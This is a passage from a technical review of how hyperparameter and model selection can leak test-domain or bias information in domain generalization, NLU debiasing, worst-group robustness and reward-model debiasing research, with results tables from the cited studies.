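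The dataset's construction suggests an explanation. Suppose the 90% domain is the unseen one. The rule trains one model on the 80% domain and tests it on the 10% domain, then does the reverse. If both models rely on the color pattern they learned, they score about 10% and 20%. A model that has learned nothing scores 50%, so the rule favors settings under which the model barely learns. This fits ERM's published scores of 50.0% and 50.1% on the first two domains under this rule. When the 10% domain is the unseen one, the two training domains agree about color, so the rule favors models that rely on color, and these score 10% on the unseen domain.

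The rule works only if the differences among the training domains resemble the difference between them and the test domain. A researcher who tunes a reward model by holding out a bias family makes a similar assumption.

Colored MNIST is an extreme case, but later results on ordinary images are not much more encouraging. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) tested a more careful version of the idea in two stages. Zaveri first trained models with 64 settings for each test domain of VLCS and Office-Home, then used all the test results to design a selection rule. The rule keeps the 16 settings with the best pooled validation accuracy. For each of these, it takes the average accuracy on left-out training domains, subtracts the standard deviation between those domains, and picks the setting with the highest result. In the second stage, Zaveri froze the rule and applied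 it to two datasets that had not been used to design it.

On those datasets, the new rule beat pooled validation by 0.1 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0. As Zaveri intended, the rule always picked a setting with a better leave-one-domain-out score than the setting chosen by pooled validation, but its pick did better on only 5 of the 14 test domains and worse on the other 9.

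Zaveri offers several possible reasons but does not claim to have established any of them. The shifts between known domains may not resemble the shift to a new domain. Each model used for scoring trains on one domain fewer than the final model, so the rule tunes the settings for a slightly different problem. Scores on single domains are also noisy.

The two-stage design addresses an easily missed kind of leakage. A selection rule that uses no test-domain data can still reflect test results if the researcher designed it by checking which version did best on the same benchmark. In a later exploratory analysis, Zaveri compared ten rules, chose the best one on three datasets and scored it on the fourth. The chosen rules averaged 0.4 points worse than pooled validation.

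Pooled validation did fairly well in the first stage. The setting it chose averaged 0.9 points below the best of the 64, compared with 2.1 points for the plain leave-one-domain-out average. The 0.9-point gap is probably an overestimate because of the winner's curse. None of these datasets reverses a relationship the way Colored MNIST does, and ordinary validation can be a reasonable guide when there is no such reversal.

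### Is an oracle result an upper bound or an invalid comparison?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommended that anyone who proposes a domain generalization method also specify how to select models for it. They considered a method without a selection rule incomplete, because choosing hyperparameters, like training, requires assumptions about how the test domain relates to the training domains. They also recommended that researchers label oracle results as such and state how they limited access to the test domain.

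They would still allow oracle results for incomplete methods, as an intermediate step. On this view, IRM's 65.2% on the third domain of Colored MNIST is a kind of upper bound. It shows that some values of $\lambda$ lead IRM to a model that mostly ignores color, whereas nothing in ERM's search came close. A better selection rule might one day find those values without test data. Researchers could then work on training and selection separately, and the oracle result would be a reason to pursue the training half.

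This is a fair argument about what training can achieve, but it doesn't make the 11.7 points evidence of protection against an unknown bias. Someone who faces an unseen domain has to pick a model, and they can't pick out a good one from 20 candidates just by knowing it exists. The study's blind selection rules would have left them with an IRM model that scores 10%.

The comparison also favors IRM by restricting what else a researcher may do with the test domain. The ERM model is right on 10% of images in a two-class task, so reversing its answers would make it right on 90%. That is far above IRM and even above the 75% that a perfect classifier of shapes would get. A researcher could discover this with a few labeled test images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly point out that, without limits on access, one could train on the test domain, and they state that oracle selection is not a valid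 way to run a benchmark.

The oracle score is not a true upper bound either. It covers only 20 settings and only the final checkpoint of each, so it can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note. In the published version, IRM scored 28.0% on DomainNet under oracle selection but 33.9% under training-domain validation, perhaps because oracle selection used only final checkpoints.

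The oracle score, the supposed bound, also depends on the size of the search. Running ERM on PACS with 100 settings instead of 20 barely changed accuracy under training-domain validation (85.5% to 85.2%) but raised the oracle score from 86.7% to 88.0%. The gap between the two selection rules more than doubled, from 1.2 to 2.8 points, although the training method was the same. A paper that reports an oracle result therefore needs to include the number of candidates searched.

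IRM's inventors used Colored MNIST to illustrate the method, but success there doesn't prove that IRM's training works in general. IRM can do worse than ERM on a close variant of the problem. Kamath and colleagues changed the numbers so that shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, while color agrees 80% of the time in one training domain and 75% in the other. They then computed the loss, assuming unlimited data, when color agrees only 10% of the time. The loss was 0.18 for the ideal form of IRM, 0.28 for ERM, and 0.38 for the simplified form behind the practical method.

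### Pretraining can also reveal the test domain

Controlling model selection does not remove every source of information about the test domain. For all datasets except the two based on MNIST, DomainBed starts from a network already trained to classify labeled photos from ImageNet. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that this pretraining leaks information about the unseen domain when that domain also consists of photos.

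To test this, they compared two ways of training with ERM. Fine-tuning updates the whole network, while linear probing updates only the last layer and so depends more on what the network learned from ImageNet. Linear probing did better on Office-Home (67.9% against 65.5%). On PACS, it matched fine-tuning when photos were the unseen domain (97.7% against 97.4%) but fell far behind on sketches (45.9% against 77.1%). In most cases, linear probing did relatively better the more closely the test domain resembled ImageNet.

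They then tried networks pretrained on unlabeled images. With one such network, fine-tuning on Office-Home scored 57.3% and linear probing scored 43.4%, so the training domains mattered again. They recommend comparing methods on networks that were pretrained this way or not pretrained at all.

A developer who wants the most accurate model should use the best pretrained network available, even if it was pretrained on labeled data. But a researcher who claims that a method transfers knowledge from the training domains to an unseen one has to rule out that the knowledge came from pretraining. Unlike selection leakage, this problem comes from the initial weights, so no selection rule can remove it.

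Yu and colleagues also found that they could reduce the gain from oracle selection by using one setting for several unseen domains, instead of tuning separately for each as researchers usually do. A shared setting is harder to fit to any one domain. On one half of NICO++, a dataset of photos with different backgrounds, oracle selection added 1.26 points with one test domain and 0.72 with three. On the other half, it added 0.49 and 0.10. Yu and colleagues also point out that DomainBed's protocol has a loophole that lets a researcher look at test results first and then narrow the range from which the search draws its settings.

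The rankings changed when ten methods were rerun with pretraining without labels and, on the larger datasets, with two unseen domains at a time. The table shows each method's average lead over ERM, in points, under training-domain validation. The first column uses the old protocol, and the other two use the new one, each with a different network.

| Method | Old protocol | New, ResNet-50 | New, ViT-B/16 |
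|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | +3.3 | +3.3 | +2.0 |
| CORAL | +1.3 | +2.1 | +0.1 |
| RSC | −0.6 | +2.2 | +0.2 |
| Fishr | +0.6 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| SagNet | +0.6 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| IRM | −2.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Fishr and SagNet each dropped five places on ResNet-50, but most of the differences are so small that changes in rank mean little. However, SWAD, which looks for solutions where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly, came first every time, and its lead of 2 to 3 points is a real gain under blind selection. The finding that nothing clearly beats ERM therefore applied only to the methods in DomainBed. SWAD is not aimed at any particular bias, and none of these datasets contains a reversal like the one in Colored MNIST, so its performance under such a reversal is unknown.

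### Selection in work from 2025 and 2026

Training-domain validation has become a common default. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026), for example, follows DomainBed's protocol and uses training-domain validation in all its experiments. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognizing people's activities from sensor data, mainly uses the same rule. It also includes oracle selection, but warns that this compromises the integrity of benchmarking.

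The default has a weakness even when nothing reverses between domains, because it rewards average accuracy. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example with two predictors. One has 30% error on every domain, and the other has no errors on half of the domains and 50% error on the rest. The second does better on pooled data, with an average error of 25%, although it is no better than guessing on half of the domains.

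Some researchers have followed the first DomainBed recommendation and proposed their own selection rules. The published DomainBed paper mentions three earlier ideas: choosing hyperparameters by results on a separate dataset, choosing by the method's own training loss, and using a rule built for one algorithm. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) proposes a more recent rule. Such a rule can support an unknown-bias claim only if it passes the sort of test Zaveri set, on datasets its designer did not use to develop it.

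Better selection could still improve results a lot, at least on some tasks. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compared checkpoints chosen on the training domains with the best checkpoint for the test domain from the same run. When the models combined three types of domain generalization technique, selection on the training domains captured about 53% of the available gain over ERM in one test scenario and 26% in another. One model was 1.0 point below ERM with the checkpoint chosen on the training domains and 2.8 points above it with the best checkpoint for the test domain. Some of that difference is luck, and DomainBed's limit of one test-domain evaluation per hyperparameter setting would have prevented much of it.

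## Can a method be said to handle unknown biases if it was tuned on a known one?

Domain generalization methods use information about which source each training example came from. Some debiasing methods for language and vision are presented as needing even less, only ordinary training data with nothing that describes the bias. This is usually true for training, but for tuning it varies by paper. In vision, whether it is true for tuning can determine whether a method beats ERM.

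### A weak model that flags the easy examples

The methods tested on HANS in the earlier experiments mostly relied on a bias-only model with handmade features of word overlap. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, replaced it with a model that finds biased examples automatically. They call the approach self-debiasing. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

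The idea came from an experiment with an artificial bias. The researchers added a digit to the hypothesis in 30% of MNLI's training pairs and made it match the correct label in 60% to 90% of those. Early in training, BERT scored 100% on test pairs where the digit matched the label and almost 0% where it didn't. They concluded that a model that has seen little data relies mostly on biases. Self-debiasing uses this reliance in three steps.

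1. Train a copy of BERT on a small random sample of the training data. For MNLI, this is 2,000 pairs and three passes.
2. Use this weak model to predict the labels of the remaining training pairs. If it gives a pair's correct label a high probability $p_b$, treat the pair as probably biased.
3. Train the main model with less weight on those pairs. The simplest version is reweighting, which gives each pair a weight of $1 - p_b$.

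Utama and colleagues also combined the weak model with product of experts and with confidence regularization, their earlier method. Because down-weighting discards useful data, they added an optional annealing step that makes the weak model's probabilities less extreme during training. In a three-label task, a pair with $p_b = 0.95$ has a weight of about 0.10 by the end of training instead of 0.05.

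They chose the settings using training data only. They tried 20 combinations of sample size and number of passes, and looked for a weak model that was 60% to 70% accurate on training pairs it hadn't seen and made more than 90% of its predictions with confidence above 0.9. Neither condition uses HANS. They fixed the annealing setting at one value for all three of their tasks.

Ordinary training scored 61.5% on HANS. The table shows the scores after debiasing, averaged over five runs for the self-debiased models.

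| Method | Bias known in advance | Self-debiasing | Self-debiasing with annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 69.2 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
| Product of experts | 67.9 | 68.5 | 66.8 |
| Confidence regularization | 69.1 | 67.7 | 67.1 |

The gains of 5.3 to 8.2 points are close to those of the known-bias methods. The known-bias scores come from earlier papers, and results for one method can differ by several points between papers, so the table can't show which column is best. But the table is good evidence that a researcher can reduce a model's reliance on word overlap without using word overlap to train the model or choose settings.

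Product of experts lowered accuracy on ordinary MNLI data from 84.5% to 80.7%, or to 81.9% with annealing. The drop was larger on a second task, deciding whether two questions are duplicates. With self-debiased product of experts, the F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) for duplicates fell from 87.9 to 77.4 on ordinary questions. On PAWS, a challenge set of question pairs that share many words, the score for non-duplicates rose from 17.6 to 69.4, but the score for duplicates fell from 48.7 to 44.1. Some of the gain may therefore come from answering "not a duplicate" more often.

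### Four other datasets

A method for unknown biases should help on more than one challenge set. Utama and colleagues tested their MNLI models trained with confidence regularization on four other inference datasets, without retuning. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, relative to ordinary training.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Word overlap known | Self-debiasing | With annealing |
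|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 55.2 | +1.2 | +3.0 | +2.1 |
| RTE | 63.6 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| GLUE diagnostic | 58.6 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| SciTail | 65.4 | +1.4 | +0.4 | +1.0 |

Both self-debiased versions improved on all four datasets, by an average of 1.1 points, while the version built against word overlap improved on two and averaged 0.4. The direction of these results supports the claim that self-debiasing is broader, but the gains are small and the paper doesn't report the spread between runs for this table. Without SICK, plain self-debiasing gains an average of 0.4 points, much less than it gains on HANS.

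### What the choice of method itself reveals

Even if a method's settings were chosen without HANS, the dataset may have influenced which methods researchers developed and which ones later researchers heard about. If many groups try ideas and only those that raise HANS scores become well known, then choosing a well-known method indirectly uses information about HANS.

Luck explains little of self-debiasing's gain of 5 to 8 points. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.9 points, as in one of the HANS experiments, an average of five runs has a standard error of 0.85 points. The best of 20 equally good methods would then score about 1.6 points too high.

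It is harder to rule out that the method does well because it suits this type of bias. Self-debiasing assumes that biases are what a weak model learns first, and word overlap fits that assumption very well. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, trained a very small version of BERT on MNLI as their weak model. It was right on 99.8% of HANS pairs where the overlap heuristic works and 0.4% of pairs where the heuristic fails. Such a weak model would miss a bias that takes a large model or a lot of data to learn, and HANS scores don't measure how well the method handles that kind of bias. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, accept that not every bias will be simple, but expect complex ones to do less harm because models are less prone to learn them. That is plausible, but none of these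 experiments tests it.

There is some evidence that weak models can find biases outside the usual list. Sanh and colleagues examined 1,000 training pairs that their weak model got wrong with high confidence. Most fit the two known patterns, negation words and high word overlap. The researchers also noticed that hypotheses with negative words such as "dull" or "boring" often led to the answer "contradiction". They left this pattern for future work, so it isn't known whether their debiased model relied on it less.

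Later papers can also inherit settings chosen with challenge data. Utama and colleagues fixed their annealing setting without such data, but then compared six values on PAWS and recommended 0.6 or 0.8. Anyone who follows that recommendation and reports a PAWS result has indirectly tuned on PAWS. Yu and colleagues warned about the same problem with search ranges.

### The same idea under other selection rules

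Three other groups built methods on the idea that simple models capture biases, and each chose settings differently.

Clark and colleagues train a small model and a large one together, so that the small one absorbs simple patterns, and then discard the small one. The training loss is the loss of the two models' combined prediction plus $w$ times the loss of the small model alone. An extra step discourages the two models from using the same information.

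In their 2019 paper, the same three researchers had tuned a penalty on test sets. This time they set aside development data with the same shift as the test set. For VQA-CP, they took 40,000 questions out of the test set. They also set aside such data for two image tasks and for MNLI Hard, which consists of pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. They had no such data for HANS and reused the MNLI Hard settings there instead of tuning on it.

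They acknowledge that this still uses information about the test distribution. They tried to limit that use by setting $w = 0.2$ in every experiment. Choosing $w$ separately for each dataset would have added less than a point on any of them, and nothing on VQA-CP or MNLI. Accuracy rose from 57.7% to 68.4% on VQA-CP, from 75.6% to 77.6% on MNLI Hard, and from 61.0% to 64.4% on HANS.

The 3.4-point gain on HANS is the most useful of these results for an unknown-bias claim, though it is the smallest in the table below. The researchers tuned against biases such as hypothesis wording and then tested against word overlap. A method tuned on a known bias can support an unknown-bias claim through its score on a different bias that nobody used for tuning. Some doubt remains because the researchers also tried taking the small model from BERT's lower layers, dropped the idea when they got no positive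 results, and don't say which test set showed this.

Using the same setting for both methods can also favor one of them. On VQA-CP, the full method beat a version without the extra step by 9.3 points when both used $w = 0.2$, the best value for the full method. With $w = 0.1$, the simpler version rose from 59.1% to 65.4%, which reduced the difference to 3.0 points.

Sanh and colleagues combine their small BERT with the main model in a product of experts. The size of the weak model controls the strength of the debiasing. With a weak model about ten times as large, the main model scored 97% on the non-entailed half of HANS but 3% on the entailed half and 28% on MNLI. Ordinary validation data would rule out a weak model that large, but would not show which of the smaller ones is best for HANS. The paper lists the settings used for HANS but does not say which data were used to choose them.

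To test transfer to other datasets, they varied one loss weight and selected models on each target dataset's own development set. Even so, the results were mixed. Product of experts gained 4.4 points on SciTail but lost 6.1 on the GLUE diagnostic set.

In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) attach a small bias model to one of BERT's lower layers and train both together. They report that they tuned on the out-of-distribution test sets, and that Sanh and colleagues had done so too. To reduce the effect of this tuning, they used the same configuration for natural language inference, fact checking and duplicate-question detection.

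| Method | Data used to choose settings | HANS, ordinary | HANS, debiased | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utama and colleagues | Training data only | 61.5 | 66.8 to 69.7 | 5.3 to 8.2 |
| Clark and colleagues | Data with other biases | 61.0 | 64.4 | 3.4 |
| Sanh and colleagues | Not stated for HANS | 62.4 | 67.9 to 68.8 | 5.5 to 6.3 |
| Ghaddar and colleagues | Test sets, including HANS | 62.4 | 71.2 | 8.8 |

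The method tuned on HANS has the largest gain, but the methods differ in other ways too, so the table doesn't measure the effect of tuning.

Ghaddar and colleagues argue that a configuration that works on three tasks may also work on completely unknown data. Using the same configuration for all three leaves less room to fit each test, and they found that several nearby settings worked about equally well. But they had already seen all three test sets. They could have tested the argument by choosing the configuration on two tasks and scoring it on the third.

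### Settings tuned on one question-answering bias

*Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) tests whether settings tuned on one bias also work for others. The researchers debiased BERT on SQuAD, a dataset in which a model answers a question by picking out words from a passage. They targeted six biases, one at a time, with Learned-Mixin+H and confidence regularization. Both are known-bias methods, since they receive a model of the bias in question.

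The tuning used only the first bias in the table below, a preference for answers close to words from the question. AdversarialQA, one of the datasets used for tuning, was also one of the three on which the paper reports results. The table shows the change in F1 score relative to ordinary training, averaged over those three datasets. Resampling, which balances the training data, had no debiasing settings to tune.

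| Bias addressed | Resampling | Learned-Mixin+H | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer close to question words (used for tuning) | +0.6 | −1.3 | +2.8 |
| Similar wording in question and answer | −0.4 | −5.0 | +2.7 |
| Number of matching names in the passage | +1.0 | −3.6 | +2.3 |
| Words shared by question and passage | +0.3 | −8.2 | +1.5 |
| Short answers | −2.7 | −8.0 | +2.4 |
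| Position relative to the question's subject | −1.5 | −5.8 | +2.2 |

Both tuned methods did best on the bias used to tune them, and Mikula and colleagues describe the differences as often large. That description is fair for Learned-Mixin+H, which lost 1.3 points on that bias and an average of 6.1 on the others. But confidence regularization did less than 0.1 points better on the tuning bias than on the next-best one, and each figure comes from a single training run.

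The resampling results help separate the effect of tuning from the difficulty of each bias. Resampling also did better than its average on the tuning bias, so that bias may be easier to correct, but it did best on a different bias. The pattern is clearer on AdversarialQA alone, where confidence regularization gained 1.4 points on the tuning bias and nothing on any other. Tuning therefore probably had an effect, but these results don't establish its size.

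The best penalty weight also changed with the rest of the method. In 2019, Clark and colleagues chose a weight of 2.0 for Learned-Mixin+H on Adversarial SQuAD. Mikula and colleagues used a different kind of bias model and chose 0.4.

A higher score on another dataset doesn't prove that a model relies less on a bias. Mikula and colleagues measured reliance directly by splitting SQuAD's validation questions into those where the bias helps and those where it doesn't, then comparing accuracy on the two parts. Confidence regularization against the tuning bias raised the average F1 score by 2.8 points, but measured reliance on that bias also rose by 1.1 points. They suggest that question-answering datasets share biases, so a model can do well on a new dataset by using the same shortcut.

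### Worst-group accuracy and Just Train Twice

In vision, researchers often measure bias by dividing the test data into groups, each combining a correct label with a feature that should not matter. Waterbirds, for example, has photos of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, which makes four groups. In training, most birds appear on the matching background, and waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the images. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair, and the rare group is blond men.

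Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. The 2025 paper *NeuronTune* defines it using $f$ for the model, $\mathcal{G}$ for the set of groups and $\mathcal{D}_g$ for the test examples in group $g$.

$$\text{WGA} = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \text{Acc}(f, \mathcal{D}_g)$$

High average accuracy can hide very low accuracy on one group. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports that ERM classified 95.6% of CelebA images correctly overall but only 47.2% of those of blond men.

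Just Train Twice resembles self-debiasing. It trains an ordinary model for a few epochs and collects the training examples that this model gets wrong. It then trains a second model on data in which each of those examples appears $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times. On Waterbirds, 19% of the collected examples were waterbirds on land, 16 times their share of the training data. Training uses no group labels.

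Liu and colleagues chose the length of the first stage, the value of $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ and the ordinary hyperparameters by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. This is oracle selection on separate images, since those labels identify the bias that the test measures. They say so plainly and also report results from tuning without the labels. The table compares worst-group test accuracy after tuning for average and for worst-group validation accuracy. CVaR DRO and Learning from Failure are two other methods that use no group labels in training.

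| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

Just Train Twice loses 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA when it is tuned for average accuracy. This tuning typically led to weaker regularization (less restraint on the model's weights) and longer training, both of which let the model fit the common groups too closely.

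Very few labels are enough to recover the difference. With 119 images, a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, Just Train Twice still reached 86.9%, although it fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, 993 images worked as well as the full set. The method is therefore practical for someone who knows the bias and can label a few examples. Liu and colleagues note that the user must know the spurious feature to define the groups, and they leave open whether such methods can work without any group labels.

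### How much of the gain came from tuning

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues gave every method the same search of 50 random hyperparameter combinations, running each combination five times. They selected the combination and the stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy.

Liu and colleagues had reported that Just Train Twice beat ERM by an average of 16.2 points on four datasets. In the new comparison, the lead was 0.6 points. On CelebA, ERM now scored 79.7%, up from 47.2% in the earlier paper, and Just Train Twice scored 75.6%. Its only clear lead was 6.5 points on CivilComments, a dataset of toxic online comments. The two papers may differ in other details, but most of the original gain probably came from comparing the method with a poorly tuned baseline.

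They then selected models by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. The table shows worst-group test accuracy, averaged over the four datasets. Reweighting draws examples from rare classes or groups more often, while subsampling discards examples until all classes or groups are the same size. Group DRO puts more weight on groups with a high training loss.

| Method | Group labels in training | Selected by worst group | Selected by average |
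|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Class reweighting | No | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Class subsampling | No | 69.6 | 45.2 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Under blind selection, Just Train Twice is 3.5 points worse than ERM, while class reweighting, which only balances the labels and has no extra settings, is 5.2 points better. The gain from class reweighting depends on the rare group also belonging to a rare class, as blond men do.

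Idrissi and colleagues concluded that group labels matter more for model selection than for training. In their results, ERM with group labels used only for selection scores 73.5%, while group DRO with labels used only for training scores 65.6%. Calling a method free of group labels because it doesn't train on them therefore overlooks their more valuable use, which is model selection.

### Changing the data used for tuning

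Average and worst-group accuracy are two points on a scale. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, varied the tuning data continuously with the formula

$$\text{Acc}(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}\,\text{Acc}_g}{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}}$$

where $p_g$ is group $g$'s share of the data and $\text{Acc}_g$ is the accuracy on it. At $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary average accuracy, and at $\alpha = 0$ every group counts equally. Negative values favor rare groups.

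Suppose one group makes up 90% of the data and another makes up 10%. Model A is right on 95% of the first group and 40% of the second, while model B is right on 88% and 70%. Model A scores higher at $\alpha = 1$, with 89.5% to B's 86.2%, but B scores higher at $\alpha = 0$, with 79% to A's 67.5%. The choice of $\alpha$ therefore affects how biased the selected model is, even though training hasn't changed.

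Shrestha and colleagues trained nine versions of each method and chose among them using seven values of $\alpha$ from −1 to 2. On CelebA, accuracy on blond men varied most for three methods that use bias labels in training: group DRO, group reweighting and RUBi, a method first built for visual question answering. It varied least for two others, including IRM, but neither improved on ordinary training. The researchers couldn't reproduce the published CelebA results for Learning from Failure. At its default setting, that method scored 86% on the rarest group but did poorly on the rest.

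They also tested whether handling one bias helps with others. Their dataset, Biased MNIST, shows digits with seven features that each tend to go with the correct answer, including color, texture and position. When a method was given information about one feature, it generally relied on that feature less than when the feature was hidden. Group DRO, group reweighting and RUBi still relied heavily on the features that remained hidden. Averaged over which feature was revealed, group DRO scored 27.2% with all groups counted equally, against 42.0% for ordinary training.

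Learning from Failure, which needs no bias labels in training, scored 56.6%, an encouraging result with several biases present at once. But Shrestha and colleagues chose each method's settings in this comparison by group-balanced validation accuracy, so the 14.6-point gain shows what training without bias labels can achieve when tuning uses those labels. They recommend that researchers disclose any use of the test distribution in model selection and also report results with other tuning distributions.

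### Group labels in work from 2025 and 2026

Many researchers still use group labels to choose the final model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares many methods, some designed to work without group labels, and selects every method's checkpoint by worst-group accuracy. The stated reason is to keep the comparison fair. Using the same rule for every method is better than using different rules, but some methods benefit from it more than others, as the results for ERM and Just Train Twice show.

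*SpurCon* (2026), on medical images, uses a more careful version of the same rule. It picks the settings with the highest mean worst-group accuracy across seeds minus the standard deviation. This discourages settings that did well by chance on one seed, but the choice still depends on knowing the groups.

Other papers now separate methods by where they use group labels. *SAGE* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 88.7% on Waterbirds for DISC, which uses no group labels in training or validation. That is about the same as CnC (88.5%), which uses them only for validation, and below DFR (92.9%), which also trains on the labeled validation data. A method can therefore score well on this benchmark without group labels. But Waterbirds has been in use for years and its bias is well known, so a method can reflect knowledge of that bias even if it uses no group labels.

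Group labels can also be misleading when there are few examples. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) compares tuning by worst-group loss and by total loss over 20 runs. With 26,000 training examples per run, tuning by worst-group loss improved the worst group's results. With 260, it could be unreliable because the loss on a small group is a noisy estimate, and tuning by total loss was often safer. The 119 images that were enough for Just Train Twice on Waterbirds may therefore not be enough elsewhere.

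## How are debiased reward models chosen today, and where can information leak?

Tuning can bring in information that training leaves out, such as group labels. Reward model datasets rarely come with these labels, but researchers still have to choose a debiasing strength, a variant of the method and a checkpoint. Five papers from 2025 and 2026 illustrate how they choose, though five are too few to establish what is typical. Shinoda and colleagues edit reward models that others have already trained, as do Fein and colleagues. Li and colleagues add a penalty during training, and Srivastava and colleagues add rewritten training pairs. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) look for a reward model's biases, then train against the ones they find.

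Four of the five papers report results on RewardBench or its successor, RewardBench 2. The original RewardBench has 2,985 prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, including a set of harder chat questions. Each prompt comes with a better and a worse response, and a reward model is right if it scores the better one higher.

| Paper | Biases targeted | Basis for choosing settings and checkpoint | Data reported | Seeds |
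|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shinoda and colleagues | Length, paragraphs, word overlap, exclamation marks, bold text | 500 RewardBench items | Rest of RewardBench, RM-Bench, AlpacaEval 2.0, MT-Bench, TruthfulQA | Not stated |
| Fein and colleagues | Length, expressed uncertainty, answer position | Strength of 1 throughout, except for stated confidence, where they report three strengths | Four question sets, RewardBench 2, AlpacaEval | No reward model training; edits to five existing models |
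| Li and colleagues | Length, sycophancy, format | Strength: RewardBench accuracy and a measure of length bias. Checkpoint: the final one, in the experiment on two biases at once | RewardBench, RM-Bench, nine capability benchmarks, ArenaHard, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval | Single figures without a spread in the main results |
| He and colleagues | Whatever shortcuts their explainer finds | Not stated | RewardHackBench, JudgeBiasBench, JudgeBench | Three for the explainer; not stated for the debiased reward models |
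| Srivastava and colleagues | None named in advance | Weight of 1 on the added tie pairs; comparison of variants on RewardBench and reWordBench | RewardBench, reWordBench, WildGuardTest, GSM8K | Several training runs |

### Editing a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues remove a bias by finding a direction for it in the reward model's final internal state, the list of numbers from which the model computes its score. For length, they take concise and verbose versions of the same correct answers, average the internal state over each group, and subtract one average from the other. After scaling the difference to a length of one, they have a direction $\mathbf{p}$. When the model scores a new response with internal state $\mathbf{h}$, they replace that state with

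$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha(\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

At $\alpha = 1$, nothing is left of $\mathbf{h}$ along $\mathbf{p}$, so the score can no longer depend on that direction.

They tested this on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. They found the direction from 293 prompts, then scored 64 responses to each of 512 other prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.10 to 0.04 in absolute value, averaged over five reward models. The edit also lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%.

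This is good evidence for the known-bias claim. Testing on separate prompts shows that the correction works beyond the examples that produced it, but it isn't evidence about any bias other than length. The method also worked less well on some known biases. When Fein and colleagues removed a direction for agreeing with the user, they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or making something else worse.

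Shinoda and colleagues edit individual neurons. For each of their five biases, they find the $k$ neurons whose activity rises most consistently with the feature and the $k$ whose activity falls most consistently. They hold those neurons at their median values whenever the model scores a response. They aim to estimate how two responses would compare if they had the same length, number of exclamation marks and so on.

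The method allows seven values of $k$ for each bias, which gives $7^5 = 16{,}807$ combinations. An automatic search tried 100 of these on 500 randomly chosen RewardBench items, and the remaining items served as the test set. This split keeps the test score from being inflated by settings that happen to suit the search items. The search still uses target information, though, because both parts contain the same kinds of prompts and the same differences in style. Regardless of this leak, the results support the known-bias claim, because the method defines its five biases in advance.

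Tuning can't have added much to the RewardBench results, because the gains there are tiny. Accuracy rose from 88.96% to 89.13% for GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and from 86.68% to 86.80% for FsfairX, a larger model. Gains were larger when Shinoda and colleagues used the edited reward models to label training data for two language models. The language models' length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 0.4 to 4.4 points higher than with labels from the unedited reward models.

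A search this large on 500 items can also choose badly. Suppose all the settings are equally good and any two of them disagree on 2% of the items. The best of 100 would then look about 1.1 points better than it is, by the formula for the best of several noisy scores. That is several times the gain on the test items. The selected settings edit about 21,500 neurons in GRM but only 1,900 in FsfairX. On the Hard split of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the richer style, GRM improved from 45.7% to 47.6%, while FsfairX fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the difference in settings may explain the different results, and they list overfitting to the small validation set as a limitation.

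They also say that the method can mitigate unknown biases, because it reduced unnecessary lists even though lists were not among the five. Their evidence is an example response to the question "Who is Larry Page?", which has six bullet points instead of nine. Lists often appear together with bold text and paragraph breaks, which the method does target. They leave a proper test to future work.

### Training against labeled biases

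Li and colleagues train a small classifier alongside the reward model. The classifier looks at the difference between the internal states for two responses and tries to tell which response is longer. The reward model pays a penalty when the classifier succeeds, so it learns internal states that reveal less about length. In the language of information theory, the training objective is

$$\max_\phi \; I(\text{preference};\, x, y, \bar y) - \lambda\, I(\text{preference};\, b)$$

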